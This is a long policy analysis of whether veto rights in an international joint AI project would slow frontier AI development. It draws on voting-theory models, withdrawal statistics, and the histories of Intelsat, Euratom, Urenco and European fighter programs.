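|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong national program | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| Moderate program, free to leave | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Moderate program, leaving is costly | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 60% |
| The same, but values its veto | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Almost no program | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Never |

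The United States is closest to the first row, and most middle powers are closest to the last. If China were also a member, and an American veto could stop Chinese runs, Washington might value that power at 4 per run. It would then stay until others blocked more than 60% of its own runs, instead of 20%.

The calculation changes if members haven't committed to forgo parallel national runs, since a member can then do the blocked runs at home without leaving. If a joint run is worth 10 to a member, a national run is worth 6, and half the joint runs are blocked, the member averages 8 per run by staying and 6 by leaving. It has no reason to leave as long as a joint run is worth more to it than a national one. But the veto doesn't stop the work, so a project could keep all its members and still fail to slow AI.

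The main difficulty with vetoes in a joint project is that the parallel commitment which makes them effective also gives a blocked member a reason to leave.

The rule assumes that all runs are equally valuable and that members can predict how often others will block them. A government that believed one particular run would give it a decisive lead might leave after a single veto.

### Why unanimity can hold members together

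The strongest theoretical case for vetoes comes from *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, 2006), which explains why so many international organisations require unanimity. Most international organisations can't force members to obey a vote, so a member that loses a majority vote may refuse to go along with the decision. Under unanimity, the organisation acts only when every member wants it to, so no member has a reason to refuse.

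In the model in Maggi and Morelli's 2003 working paper, members repeatedly decide whether to act together, and joint action works only if all of them take part. No member knows in advance which future proposals it will like. A member that loses a vote compares how much complying would hurt it with the value of future cooperation, which it would lose by refusing.

Suppose three members vote on a series of joint actions. Each supporter of an action gains 6 and each opponent loses 4, and each member is equally likely to support or oppose it. If everyone complies, majority rule gives each member an average gain of 1.75 per decision. Unanimity gives only 0.75, because a single opponent can stop an action that would benefit the group as a whole.

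Majority rule is therefore better, but only if the losing member complies. By complying, it gives up 4 now in return for an average of 1.75 from each later decision. In this example, it complies only if it values each decision at least 70% as much as the one before. If it values later decisions less than that, majority rule breaks down and unanimity is the best rule the members can sustain.

Governments care less about future decisions when they may soon lose office or when decisions are rare. Both could be true of votes on frontier training runs. Maggi and Morelli also find that an organisation may do best with unanimity for high-stakes questions and majority rule for technical ones. For example, a joint AI project might require unanimity to start a frontier run and a majority to buy chips.

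#### Does this apply to a blocked member?

The argument explains why members that oppose a joint run might stay, since a veto protects them from having to take part. It explains much less about members that wanted the run. In the main model, those members can't go ahead alone because the action needs everyone.

Maggi and Morelli drop this assumption in an extension. If enough members vote in favour to make the action worthwhile, they go ahead without the rest as a "coalition of the willing". For a frontier training run, the United States may be enough on its own. Unanimity would then keep the project together only in the sense that no member has to join a run it dislikes, and the run would still take place.

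The assumption that everyone must take part fits a pause better than a training run, because a pause slows frontier development only if every leading developer stops. If the pause is the joint action, the model implies that members who care little about future cooperation will observe it only when all of them want it. But under a veto with parallel commitments, one cautious member can impose a pause on everyone else, which gives members that wanted to continue the same reason to disobey as the losing side in a majority vote.

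Compensation might persuade some members to wait. Maggi and Morelli find that payments to the losing side make it easier to sustain decisions that some members dislike. But the winners may refuse to pay, and members may misrepresent what they want to collect payment. In a joint AI project, a government could claim to want a dangerous run so that others would pay it to wait.

Members could also respond to frequent vetoes by changing the voting rule. Maggi and Morelli note that the EU and the international standards organisation ISO moved from unanimity towards majority voting, and say it is hard to think of moves in the other direction. They attribute the shift to organisations becoming more valuable as they gain opportunities to expand, which gives members more reason to accept losing a vote. A joint AI project might also move towards majority voting, but its most cautious members would have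 to give up their vetoes.

### Why members may seldom veto the United States

A member that could easily train alone may face few vetoes. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, studied a similar situation in the UN Security Council, where several states hold vetoes but a superpower can act without the Council's approval. This outside option helps the superpower win agreements that others would veto if it couldn't act alone, though usually not on the exact terms it wants.

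The same could happen in a joint AI project. Suppose the United States wants a new training run and an ally thinks it is unsafe. The possible results have these values for each government:

| Result | United States | Cautious ally |
|---|---|---|
| No run | 0 | 0 |
| Joint run without extra safety tests | 7 | −6 |
| Joint run with extra safety tests | 5 | −2 |
| Smaller American run outside the project | 4 | −5 |

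If the United States couldn't train alone, the ally would veto the joint run with or without the extra tests. Because the United States can train alone, a veto would leave the ally with a payoff of −5. The ally would still veto a joint run without the tests, where its payoff would be −6, but it would accept one with them. The United States also prefers the joint run with tests to training alone, so the possibility of a veto is enough to get the extra tests added.

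If the ally thinks there is less than a 40% chance that the United States would train alone, it does better on average by vetoing the joint run that includes tests. If it vetoes and the United States does train alone, both governments end up worse off than with the joint run. Voeten finds that uncertainty about an outside option can lead to this kind of unilateral action, which every member would rather have avoided.

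Few vetoes could therefore mean that members agree, or that they are afraid of driving the United States out, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. The difference matters for the speed of AI, because a veto that members are afraid to use can improve the conditions of a run but won't stop it.

Maggi and Morelli suggest that when some members would lose little from a break-up, it may be best to give vetoes only to those members. This is their intuition, not a result of their model. In a joint AI project, it would mean giving a veto to the United States but not to the cautious allies most likely to use one.

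### When others can continue without the member that objects

A member that casts a veto may also have to worry about being left behind. Slapin (2011) argues in *Veto Power* that a veto gives a state power in the EU only when neither leaving nor exclusion is realistic. Otherwise, states that want to go further can tell the objector to accept their plan or leave.

Slapin's model has one state that wants a lot of change and another that wants little. To apply it to AI, suppose an eager government wants 10 units of progress and a cautious one wants 2. With a secure veto, the cautious government will accept anything up to 4, because 4 is as far from its preferred 2 as no progress is. The eager government therefore proposes 4.

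Now suppose the eager government can demand 10 and continue alone if the cautious one refuses. Each unit of distance from a government's preferred level costs it 1, so accepting 10 would cost the cautious government 8, while accepting 4 would cost it 2. What happens depends on how costly a separation would be:

| Cost of leaving to the cautious government | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | It leaves even if the other offers 4 |
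| Between 2 and 8 | It gets 4 if losing it would cost the eager government more than 6; otherwise they separate |
| More than 8 | It accepts 10 |

A cautious member is therefore in the strongest position when it could manage outside the project and the others badly want it to stay. The Netherlands might be such a member, because of ASML's chip-making machines. The others might be more willing to continue without New Zealand.

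The comparison with the EU makes a cautious government's threat to leave a joint AI project look more convincing than it is. In Slapin's model, each state gets the policy it prefers after a separation. A government that leaves an AI project can stop its own research, but it would still be exposed to a dangerous AI model that the others built. It would therefore get less of what it wants by leaving than a state in Slapin's model does.

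#### Britain's two threats

*Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* (Slapin 2007) compares two British attempts to get better terms from the European Community (now the EU). In 1974, Harold Wilson's government threatened to leave. Margaret Thatcher's government later threatened to block the Community's business instead, and in 1984 it won back about two thirds of the budget money in dispute.

The other members could have moved ahead without Britain. Slapin suggests that they gave way partly because they expected to need vetoes themselves, Germany over monetary union and France over agriculture. Slapin is interpreting their motives, but blocked members might stay in a joint AI project for the same reason. The United States might tolerate a veto over its own runs if it expected to want one later, for example if China took the lead.

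Slapin also thought it highly unlikely that any EU member could credibly threaten to leave, but Britain voted to leave nine years later. If experts could misjudge how much a member would give up to leave an organisation that had existed for decades, governments could easily make the same mistake about a new AI project.

The EU has also kept reluctant members by letting them opt out of particular policies, as Britain and Denmark did with the euro. Slapin considers such opt-outs unlikely to undermine integration unless the same states use them all the time. A joint AI project could likewise let willing members carry out a run without those that objected. Nobody would need to leave, but the objection would no longer delay the run.

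### Preparing for vetoes before anyone casts one

Members that expect vetoes can hedge by keeping chips and staff ready at home in case the project blocks a run they want. Most of the proposed promises allow national data centres, so a member could do this without breaking its word.

A member can have reason to hedge, by keeping its own chips and staff ready, well before it has reason to leave. Suppose it would respond to a block by training at home, and would gain 6 if it were ready but only 1 if it had to start from scratch. If staying ready lowers its payoff by 1 for every planned joint run, hedging is worthwhile once the chance of a block exceeds 20%. By the rule above, a member with a national run worth 6 stays until others block at least 40% of its runs.

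This could greatly weaken a veto. In the earlier example, a member with experienced staff and enough chips could match a blocked run in 3 months instead of 15, well before a 12-month block ended. The project's lead would be shorter even if nobody cast a veto.

Computing capacity at home also improves a member's bargaining position. Voeten's argument implies that a government that can credibly threaten to train AI alone wins concessions from the others, which gives it a reason to build data centres it hopes never to use for a separate project. Other members may do the same. Each of them could then leave more easily, and the joint project would depend more on goodwill.

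One way to prevent this is to make members commit their resources early. Slapin describes the political scientist Rector's argument that federations can form only if states with good alternatives can promise not to use them, and that shared institutions make the promise believable by giving states more to lose if they leave. Leicht proposes something similar for a frontier project run by middle powers. Members would commit most of the money, talent and infrastructure in advance, partly so that the US government couldn't tempt them away one at a time.

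#### Does membership remove the reason to build alone?

Supporters of the Intelsat model have argued the opposite, that bringing many countries into a joint project removes their incentive to develop frontier AI themselves. If so, members would have little reason to keep national programs as a hedge, and the project's lead over them would grow.

The claim is plausible for countries that could never afford a frontier program of their own, and for stronger members as long as the project produces better models than they could alone. But every veto on a run they wanted gives those stronger members less reason to rely on the project. In the example with gains of 10 and 6 and no penalty for leaving, membership is clearly worthwhile when others block one run in ten, but not when they block half.

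Vetoes that fall on different members at different times would be less likely to drive members out than the same number aimed at one of them. A government that loses one vote and wins the next has some reason to think the arrangement protects it too, but one that always wants to go faster than its partners does not.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 suggests how governments react when another country cuts off their access to AI. According to Leicht, the US government acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. The government gave little thought to the effect on allies, who responded with fear and disorientation.

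This export measure resembles a veto in a joint project because other countries lost access to something they wanted and couldn't overturn the decision. It differs in that one government imposed it alone, and it took away a finished model, whereas a veto on training stops a new one.

Leicht still thinks allies' best option is to secure access to American models and make the United States depend on its allies in return. But the episode made the case for allies building their own frontier program harder to dismiss.

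European leaders called for more domestic capacity in December 2026, on the day seven states launched EFAI. Income Magazine reported that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year. She wanted Europe to concentrate its investment where dependence was riskiest. About 80 companies presented some 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total.

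It is unclear how much the suspension contributed to this. The report of von der Leyen's remarks doesn't mention Fable 5, and she blamed China as well as the United States. The sums are also small compared with the projected cost of a frontier program, and some of the European plans concern cars and aircraft.

A veto in a joint project might provoke a milder reaction, because the blocked member would have had a vote and might keep using the project's existing models. The project could guarantee that access during any block. The guarantee would reassure members that mainly wanted a reliable supply of AI, but it would do little to satisfy a government that wanted the more capable model its partners had refused to build.

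## What did members of earlier joint ventures do when they were bound or blocked?

Members of earlier joint ventures mostly stayed in and did the work they wanted outside the venture. In the four cases below, only France left a project outright. Several governments had begun their national work before anyone blocked them, so it is hard to tell how much the block mattered.

All four cases are analogies, drawn from satellites, nuclear reactors, uranium enrichment and fighter aircraft. No member in any of them used a veto to slow down a whole technology.

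| Venture | Who could block it | Limit on members' own work | What members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, from 1964 | The United States, or a large group of the others | A single world system, stated as an aim | Stayed, and built separate systems |
| Euratom, from 1958 | Any member, over the research program | None that bound them | Stayed, and continued their national reactor programs |
| Urenco, from 1970 | Any of three governments | Centrifuge work went through joint companies | Stayed, and Germany gained a plant on its own soil |
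| European fighter, 1983–85 | Any government, by refusing to sign | None | France left and built its own |

### Intelsat

The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run communications satellites linking the continents. Intelsat is the model for MacAskill's AI proposal. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) puts the initial American share of the votes at 60.1%. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created, cast the American votes and managed the satellites.

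The founding treaty appears in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). With the American share at 60.1%, its voting rules worked like this:

| Decision | Votes the US needed from others | Votes others needed to block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matters | None | They could not outvote the US |
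| Fourteen important matters, including satellite types, budgets, contracts and launches | 12.5% | More than 27.4% |
| Some of these, after 60 days without agreement | 8.5% | More than 31.4% |

The United States could block any of these decisions alone, but it couldn't hold a meeting alone because a quorum had to include at least 8.5% of the votes beyond those of the largest member.

The 60-day rule weakened the Europeans' veto. If every European member objected, Washington could wait 60 days and then go ahead with Canada, Japan and Australia, which Forethought notes together held exactly 8.5%. The remaining members had 31.4%, just too little to block a decision at that point. In a joint AI project, the same rule would prevent any single veto from slowing AI by more than 60 days.

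But the rule applied only to Intelsat's first satellites, the ones needed for the launch planned for 1965 and for basic worldwide coverage by late 1967. The 12.5% requirement had no time limit for later improvements, so the Europeans could have held out on those indefinitely. Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous, so formal votes are weak evidence of how often an objection changed a plan.

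According to Forethought, the American share could never fall below 50.5%, because new members could take at most 17% of the votes in total. But a 17% cut would reduce a starting share of 60.1% to 49.9%, so the original share was probably closer to 61%.

#### The single system

Members agreed in the treaty's preamble to aim for a "single global commercial communications satellite system". Forethought describes regional systems as disallowed under the 1964 arrangements, but no article expressly bans them. The stronger limit was practical, because outside the Soviet bloc only the United States had rockets that could put a communications satellite into the high orbit it needed.

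France and West Germany ran into this limit with Symphonie, a satellite they had developed together. The United States agreed to launch it only as an experiment, with no commercial traffic. American rockets put two Symphonie satellites into orbit in 1974 and 1975. By then European governments had decided to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in December 1979.

French officials have often cited the Symphonie dispute as a reason for Ariane. It can't be the only one, because European countries had been trying to build a satellite launcher together since the early 1960s. The American condition probably strengthened an existing ambition and made it easier to fund. Once Ariane worked, the United States could no longer enforce a single system by refusing launches. A joint AI project that relied on one country's control of chips might have the same problem, because each refusal would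 give the others another reason to make their own chips.

#### The 1973 rules on separate systems

European governments had accepted the 1964 terms partly because they had no alternative. According to Forethought, they considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and settled for a promise to renegotiate later. Everyone expected the American lead to have shrunk by then.

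Intelsat also helped its members catch up by giving them free access to its inventions and technical data. When bids for a contract were equally good, the 1964 treaty also favoured spreading the work among members roughly in proportion to their shares.

The replacement treaty, which the United Nations published in its treaty series, took effect in 1973. It kept the language of a single system, but its Article XIV added a procedure for setting up separate ones:

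| Purpose of the separate system | What the member had to do first | What Intelsat could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic public services | Consult the Board of Governors | Technical compatibility |
| International public services | Supply information and consult the Assembly | Technical compatibility, significant economic harm to Intelsat, and harm to direct links between members |
| Specialised services | Supply information to the Assembly | Technical compatibility |
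| National security only | Nothing | Nothing |

Intelsat had six months to respond and could only make recommendations, which a member could apparently ignore once it had consulted the others. The consultation rule covered companies as well as governments, and is clearer on this point than Forethought's draft AI treaty. But a promise with the same terms would do little to stop members of an AI project from doing blocked work outside it. A member could carry out a blocked training run on its own after six months' notice, or immediately if the run was for its armed forces.

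The new treaty also took away the American veto. It capped each governor's votes at 40%. If the Board couldn't agree unanimously, a proposal passed with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, however few votes they held. To block a proposal, opponents needed more than a third of the votes and at least four governors. The United States had enough votes but would have needed three other governors to join it. A joint AI project could use a rule like this to protect large members without letting any of them stop a training run alone.

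Both treaties let some members pay for work that others didn't want. Under the 1964 terms, a member could decline to contribute to costs above the original estimate of $200 million, and the others could cover its share. From 1973, Intelsat could provide separate satellites to members that asked for them. Any signatory could veto Intelsat's financing of these satellites to protect its own money, but the members that wanted them could still pay for and own them.

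#### The rivals

Intelsat's members soon used this freedom, and its strongest competition came from them. Forethought describes competition from domestic systems in the 1970s and from regional ones, such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, in the 1980s. The Soviet Union, which had stayed outside Intelsat, launched a rival called Intersputnik in 1971, but it remained small.

The United States eventually joined in when President Reagan determined in November 1984 that private international satellite systems separate from Intelsat were in the national interest. In July 1985 the American communications regulator conditionally authorised several. They could carry private business networks but couldn't connect to the public telephone network, a restriction that protected much of Intelsat's income. PanAmSat launched the first of these satellites in 1988 on an Ariane rocket.

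The United States abandoned its promise to support Intelsat as the single international satellite system, although no other member had blocked an American proposal. Washington had come to favour competition, and the Cold War reasons for a single system were weakening. So a member may abandon a promise because its own policy changes, even if it has never lost a vote.

Each of these governments could have withdrawn from Intelsat on three months' notice, but none had to leave to build a rival. That fits the exit rule described earlier, that a member has little reason to leave if it can do the work at home. Intelsat still kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, according to Forethought, and became a private company in 2001.

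### Euratom

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, began work in 1958 with six members: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. Its joint research program could run for up to five years, and any of the six governments could block its adoption. The treaty hardly limited members' own research. The European Commission could ask members for their research plans and advise them against duplicating work, but they could ignore the advice.

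Euratom's six member governments agreed on two five-year programs, the second of which ended in 1967, but couldn't agree on a third. From 1968 Euratom worked from one-year programs, which combined a core that all six financed with "complementary" projects that only the interested members paid for. It returned to a multi-year program in 1973.

One of the main disputes was over which reactors to support. France had developed reactors that ran on natural uranium, partly so that Europe wouldn't depend on the United States for enriched fuel. Companies in West Germany and Italy increasingly preferred American designs that used enriched uranium. A joint program that favoured either type would have helped some members' industries more than others.

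The national programs came before the deadlock and were one of its main causes. France founded its atomic energy commission in 1945, thirteen years before Euratom started work, and tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960. West Germany was building its own reactor industry well before 1967. Each government judged joint proposals partly by what they would do for its national program.

The deadlock may then have widened the gap between the members. Euratom had helped to fund national research on fast breeder reactors, which can produce more fuel than they use, but its contracts for this work ended in 1967. France began building a breeder called Phénix the next year, and West Germany planned another with Belgium and the Netherlands. The members might well have pursued separate projects anyway, since national laboratories were already doing much of the work.

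Members of a joint AI project could have similar motives. A government might block a joint training run to protect a domestic company from competition, but cite safety as the reason. The blocked work would then be especially likely to continue outside the project, because the protected company would be free to build the model itself.

Euratom's complementary projects worked much like the EU opt-outs described earlier. They were a sensible way out of a deadlock over research, but in a joint AI project, such projects would undo the delay a veto had caused.

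### Urenco

Urenco is the closest example of a joint venture in which a member objected for reasons of safety. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to enrich uranium together in gas centrifuges. Most nuclear power stations run on lightly enriched uranium, but highly enriched uranium can be used in a bomb. The three governments brought their centrifuge work into jointly owned companies, with early plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England. They supervise the venture through a joint committee that decides unanimously.

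In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors, for which Urenco would enrich fuel. Brazil hadn't joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Many members of the Dutch parliament feared that Brazil would extract plutonium from the used fuel and make weapons, and they wanted stricter controls on the plutonium before Urenco delivered anything. The dispute lasted until 1978, when the Dutch government allowed the contract to proceed with conditions.

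The Dutch objections therefore changed the terms of the sale but didn't prevent it. Similarly, in the earlier bargaining example, the possibility of a veto was enough to add safety tests to a joint run. Brazil's program later slowed for other reasons, mainly lack of money, and only one of the eight planned reactors has entered service.

West Germany stayed in Urenco but also acquired its own enrichment plant at Gronau, close to the Dutch border. Planning was under way by the late 1970s, and the plant opened in 1985. The Brazil dispute probably strengthened the case for the plant by showing that the Dutch parliament could hold up German orders. But West Germany was a major user of enriched uranium and had no commercial enrichment plant on its territory, so it had reason to want one anyway. We can't tell from the timing alone how much the dispute contributed.

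Gronau didn't free West Germany from the Dutch veto either, because the plant belonged to Urenco and the treaty still applied to it. But the plant gave West Germany trained staff and working centrifuges, which left the country better prepared if the partnership ever broke up.

Urenco's most damaging leak came from A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors in the early 1970s. He took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons program. The leak had nothing to do with a veto, and the unanimity rule that gave each government control over Urenco's actions could not stop a departing employee from sharing what he knew.

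### European fighter aircraft

In the early 1980s, Britain, France, Italy, Spain and West Germany tried to agree on a shared fighter aircraft. They had no formal voting rule, but all five had to sign for it to be a five-country project. None had promised to stop working on fighters at home.

France wanted a fairly light fighter that could also operate from aircraft carriers, with the French company Dassault leading the design. The other countries preferred a heavier fighter and wouldn't accept French leadership. In August 1985 Britain, Italy and West Germany decided to continue without France, and Spain joined them a month later. They built the Eurofighter while France built the Rafale. Both aircraft entered service in the early 2000s.

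France left because of the disagreement, but its national program was already under way. The French government had ordered a demonstrator from Dassault in 1983, and the aircraft flew in July 1986, less than a year after the split. Britain had also hedged, with a demonstrator that flew the following month. Both governments could negotiate harder because each already had a national alternative if the talks failed.

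Nobody in these talks wanted fewer fighters. The failure to agree left Europe with two new aircraft where it might otherwise have had one, the opposite of what a cautious member of an AI project would want. The talks most closely resemble disputes over who leads a joint AI project or what kind of model it should build, which could also lead members to separate and train two frontier models.

France and Germany tried again in 2017 with the Future Combat Air System, and Spain joined in 2019. The system combines a new fighter, planned for about 2040, with drones and a shared data network. Dassault leads the work on the fighter, while Airbus represents German and Spanish industry. In 2025 Dassault demanded more control over the design and the choice of suppliers. The governments planned to settle the dispute by the end of that year but missed their deadline.

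At that point no partner had left, but they had alternatives. Germany had ordered American F-35s and more Eurofighters. Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, had said his company could build the new fighter alone. France has protected this ability for decades, so a threat to leave is more believable from France than from a partner whose industry has designed only parts of recent fighters. In a joint AI project, a threat to leave would likewise be more believable from members that kept complete development teams at home.

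### How often do governments leave?

Political scientists have found that governments rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) uses press reports and archives to count 488 exits since 1914 across 534 organisations. About a fifth were forced suspensions. The other 387 were voluntary withdrawals up to 2022, or three to four a year, and the rate hasn't been rising.

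Threats to leave are much more common. By some calculations, governments carry out only about 10% of them. They often threaten to leave to change the organisation. In 2018, for example, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union. It secured lower costs and dropped the threat before its notice period ended. Members of a joint AI project might therefore be right to doubt most threats. But a member with its own chips could leave quickly, so a wrong guess would be harder to correct.

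#### Who leaves?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries are more likely to leave when their preferred policies have moved away from those of other members. Such countries are more dissatisfied and less able to win changes from inside. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) gives the example of Britain, which left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in 1985 after most members had rejected its proposals for reform. Britain's case is closer than any of the four ventures to that of a member whose training runs others keep blocking.

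Countries that are losing power also leave more often, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. They have a reason to bargain hard before their influence shrinks further, while rising countries can wait. This suggests that a member of a joint AI project might threaten to leave when it sees its technical lead disappearing. The evidence is mixed, though. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found no significant effect from changes in a country's military capabilities.

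#### Do vetoes reduce withdrawals?

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild used earlier data from the same two researchers to test whether voting rules affect withdrawals. They looked at each country's membership of each organisation in each year from 1945 to 2014. Only 188 of the more than 160,000 observations were withdrawals, so they used a statistical method designed for rare events. With other factors held at their averages, a country was more than twice as likely to leave an organisation that could bind it by majority vote as one that could not.

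Even so, the absolute risk is small. Across all the data, about one membership in 860 ended each year. If each member's yearly risk of leaving were 0.1% under one voting rule and 0.2% under another, the chance that at least one of nine members would leave within 20 years would be about 16% under the first rule and 30% under the second.

This result supports Maggi and Morelli's argument that a veto helps keep an objecting member in. It is less informative about a member that wants to act and can't get the others to agree. The comparison group also includes organisations whose decisions bind nobody, and governments have little reason to leave those. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas tested in several ways for a link between an organisation's authority and withdrawals, and report no systematic one.

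A withdrawal by the strongest member seems much more likely to lead others to leave. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's main results, the odds that a country would leave were about 21 times as high if the organisation's largest economy had left the year before. (This figure is converted from their regression coefficient, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 63.) Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that one withdrawal doesn't usually set off others, but most withdrawals aren't by the largest economy. If the United States left a joint AI project over a veto, other members might soon have to decide whether the project was still worth their money.

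Withdrawals seldom destroy an organisation. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas doubt that there is any general link between withdrawals and an organisation's death. In later work they add that the risk rises when a founding member leaves. Even if a joint AI project survived a departure, it could lose its ability to slow AI if the member that left had the best developers.

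#### Exit as insurance

The voting rule also affects how easily members can leave. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found in *Insuring the weak* that, in organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses were more common under majority or weighted voting than under unanimity. This fits Huysmans's earlier argument that members want a right to leave when they lack a veto. If a member without a veto gains 5 from belonging to an organisation and can leave freely, the others can impose changes that reduce that gain by up to 5 before it leaves. If it can't leave, they can impose larger losses, so the right to leave can protect a member even if it never uses it.

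Intelsat fits this pattern, with weighted votes and three months' notice to leave. A joint AI project with weighted votes would find it harder to settle on a notice period. Smaller members would want an easy way out, but short notice would let the United States leave and do a blocked training run alone within months. The project could instead require longer notice from members that could train a frontier model alone sooner. Smaller governments could then leave quickly without shortening the delay to a blocked run, but the United States would have to wait longer, which might be a reason for it not to join.

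#### Coming back

About half of the countries that withdraw later return, after the organisation or their own politics has changed. The United States left UNESCO in the 1980s and returned in 2003, then left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. In 2025 it announced a third departure, to take effect on 31 December 2026.

A member that left and returned several years later would come back too late to restore a delay in AI development. By the earlier estimates, a departing member that already has staff and chips could match a blocked training run within months. It could then rejoin with the model the others had refused to build.

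### Limits of the comparison

None of the four cases above would appear in the withdrawal statistics. Intelsat's members built competing satellites without leaving, Euratom's members ran national reactor programs alongside it, and West Germany got Gronau through Urenco. France did leave the fighter talks, but the data cover only formal organisations with a treaty and a secretariat. Low withdrawal rates are therefore poor evidence that members stopped working at home. A joint AI project could keep all its members while every one of them continued AI work outside it.

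These cases are biased toward ventures in which something went wrong, since that is partly why they are well known. A venture whose members accepted a veto and quietly dropped the work would attract less attention. Four cases are also too few to separate the effect of a voting rule from that of their other differences, such as the Cold War, industrial policy and the size of the American lead.

Rival projects also took longer in aerospace than they might in AI. Ariane took about six years from approval to first flight, and the Rafale took well over a decade to enter service, so partners had time to notice a rival project and offer better terms. In the earlier example, a member with staff, know-how and enough chips needed only three months to repeat a blocked AI training run.

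The earlier ventures also made things that members could often buy elsewhere. A country without its own fighter could order American ones, and a utility could buy enriched uranium from another supplier. If a joint AI project were the only permitted source of frontier models, a blocked member couldn't buy a substitute, so it would have more reason to build one.

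## Can a veto still make AI safer if some of the work moves elsewhere?

A veto can still make AI safer when some of the work moves elsewhere, provided that members use the delay well and the blocked run is unlikely to move somewhere much more dangerous. The length of the delay isn't enough to judge whether a veto helps, because a short delay could prevent a disaster and a long one could still lead to one by pushing the work to a careless developer.

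### What members could do with a few months

MacAskill writes in Forethought's proposal that the ability to pause for even a few months at a time "could be hugely valuable" during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do much of the research and progress becomes extremely fast. If a year's progress took a month, a new model would be out of date before anyone had finished testing it. A three-month pause would let the testers catch up, and the project would need only a three-month lead to pause that long without falling behind.

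In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan estimates the effect of such a pause. In the scenario, two countries race toward AI that outperforms top human experts, and the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone stops for the first 12 months and moves its research chips to safety work, the chance falls to 29%. If both stop, it falls to 27%, so the leader's pause alone provides nearly all the benefit.

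That result depends on the favourable assumptions that the follower takes the full 12 months to catch up and that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either one finishes. Gan shows how much the second assumption matters by simulating a 24-month pause by both countries. The chance of catastrophe is 7% if the danger ends when the first country finishes, but 79% if the other country goes on to complete its own development. Even a project that used its lead well would therefore need some way to protect the world from whoever came second.

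A veto also keeps a dangerous model out of the project's own data centres. If the project had the world's largest cluster of chips, an AI that escaped human control there could do more damage than one that escaped from a smaller developer.

Members could also warn outside developers by publishing the test result that worried them, so that those developers could run the same test on their own models. A visible veto might also reassure rivals. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a leader that stops could remove one of their reasons for hurrying.

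The threat of a veto could improve safety before anyone casts one. Companies' responsible scaling policies were meant to work in a similar way, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) by Karnofsky, who worked on the first of them with the AI testing organisation METR. A company would declare it unsafe to train a model with certain abilities until it had certain protections, which would give its staff an urgent reason to build them. In a joint project, a government that wanted a training run to go ahead would have a reason to pay for the safety work its partners demanded.

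Finally, a blocked member has to pay the full cost of an outside run. If six members had planned to share a $2.8 billion run equally, one that repeated it alone would pay six times its planned share. That might deter a middle power, but probably not the largest American companies.

### How a leaking veto could do harm

A run that moves out of the project loses the project's inspectors, security staff and safety tests. The developer that takes it over may also be in a hurry. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster, and players who were behind chose it more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which somewhat supports the idea that restraint can spread. But people playing a game don't face the pressures that governments do.

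The joint project would not necessarily be safer than a national laboratory, which might be better run. MacAskill warns that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence in an international project, and that involving more countries could make its secrets harder to protect.

Governments that split up may also stop sharing what they learn about safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. In Gan's scenario, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If it learns as fast as the leader during a 12-month pause by both countries, the remaining risk falls by 22%.

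Several separate efforts may be less safe than one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) in which splitting an industry's resources among more developers shifts them toward speed. Adding developers also raises the chance that at least one misjudges a risk, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous run for a safe one. If they decide separately, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 41%. If each could veto the others, all five would have to make the same mistake before the run went ahead. A veto therefore protects well against misjudgment as long as all five stay in the project.

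Whether a delay helps or harms can depend on its timing. In Gan's scenario, the monthly risk ceiling lets the rival catch up late, which lowers the leader's own risk from 75% to 65% but raises the world's from 80% to 97%. Members who save their veto for the most dangerous model, as the limited lead gives them reason to do, could raise the world's risk in the same way.

Chips also accumulate during a block. At the growth rate Gan assumes, a project that stops for a year returns with four times as much computing power. It could skip the model it had planned and train a much larger one. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the danger of an advance depends on how far it goes, not how fast, so the jump alone adds no danger. But members would never test the skipped model, which would have given them their best evidence about the larger one. They could prevent this by requiring the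 project to restart with the blocked run at its original size.

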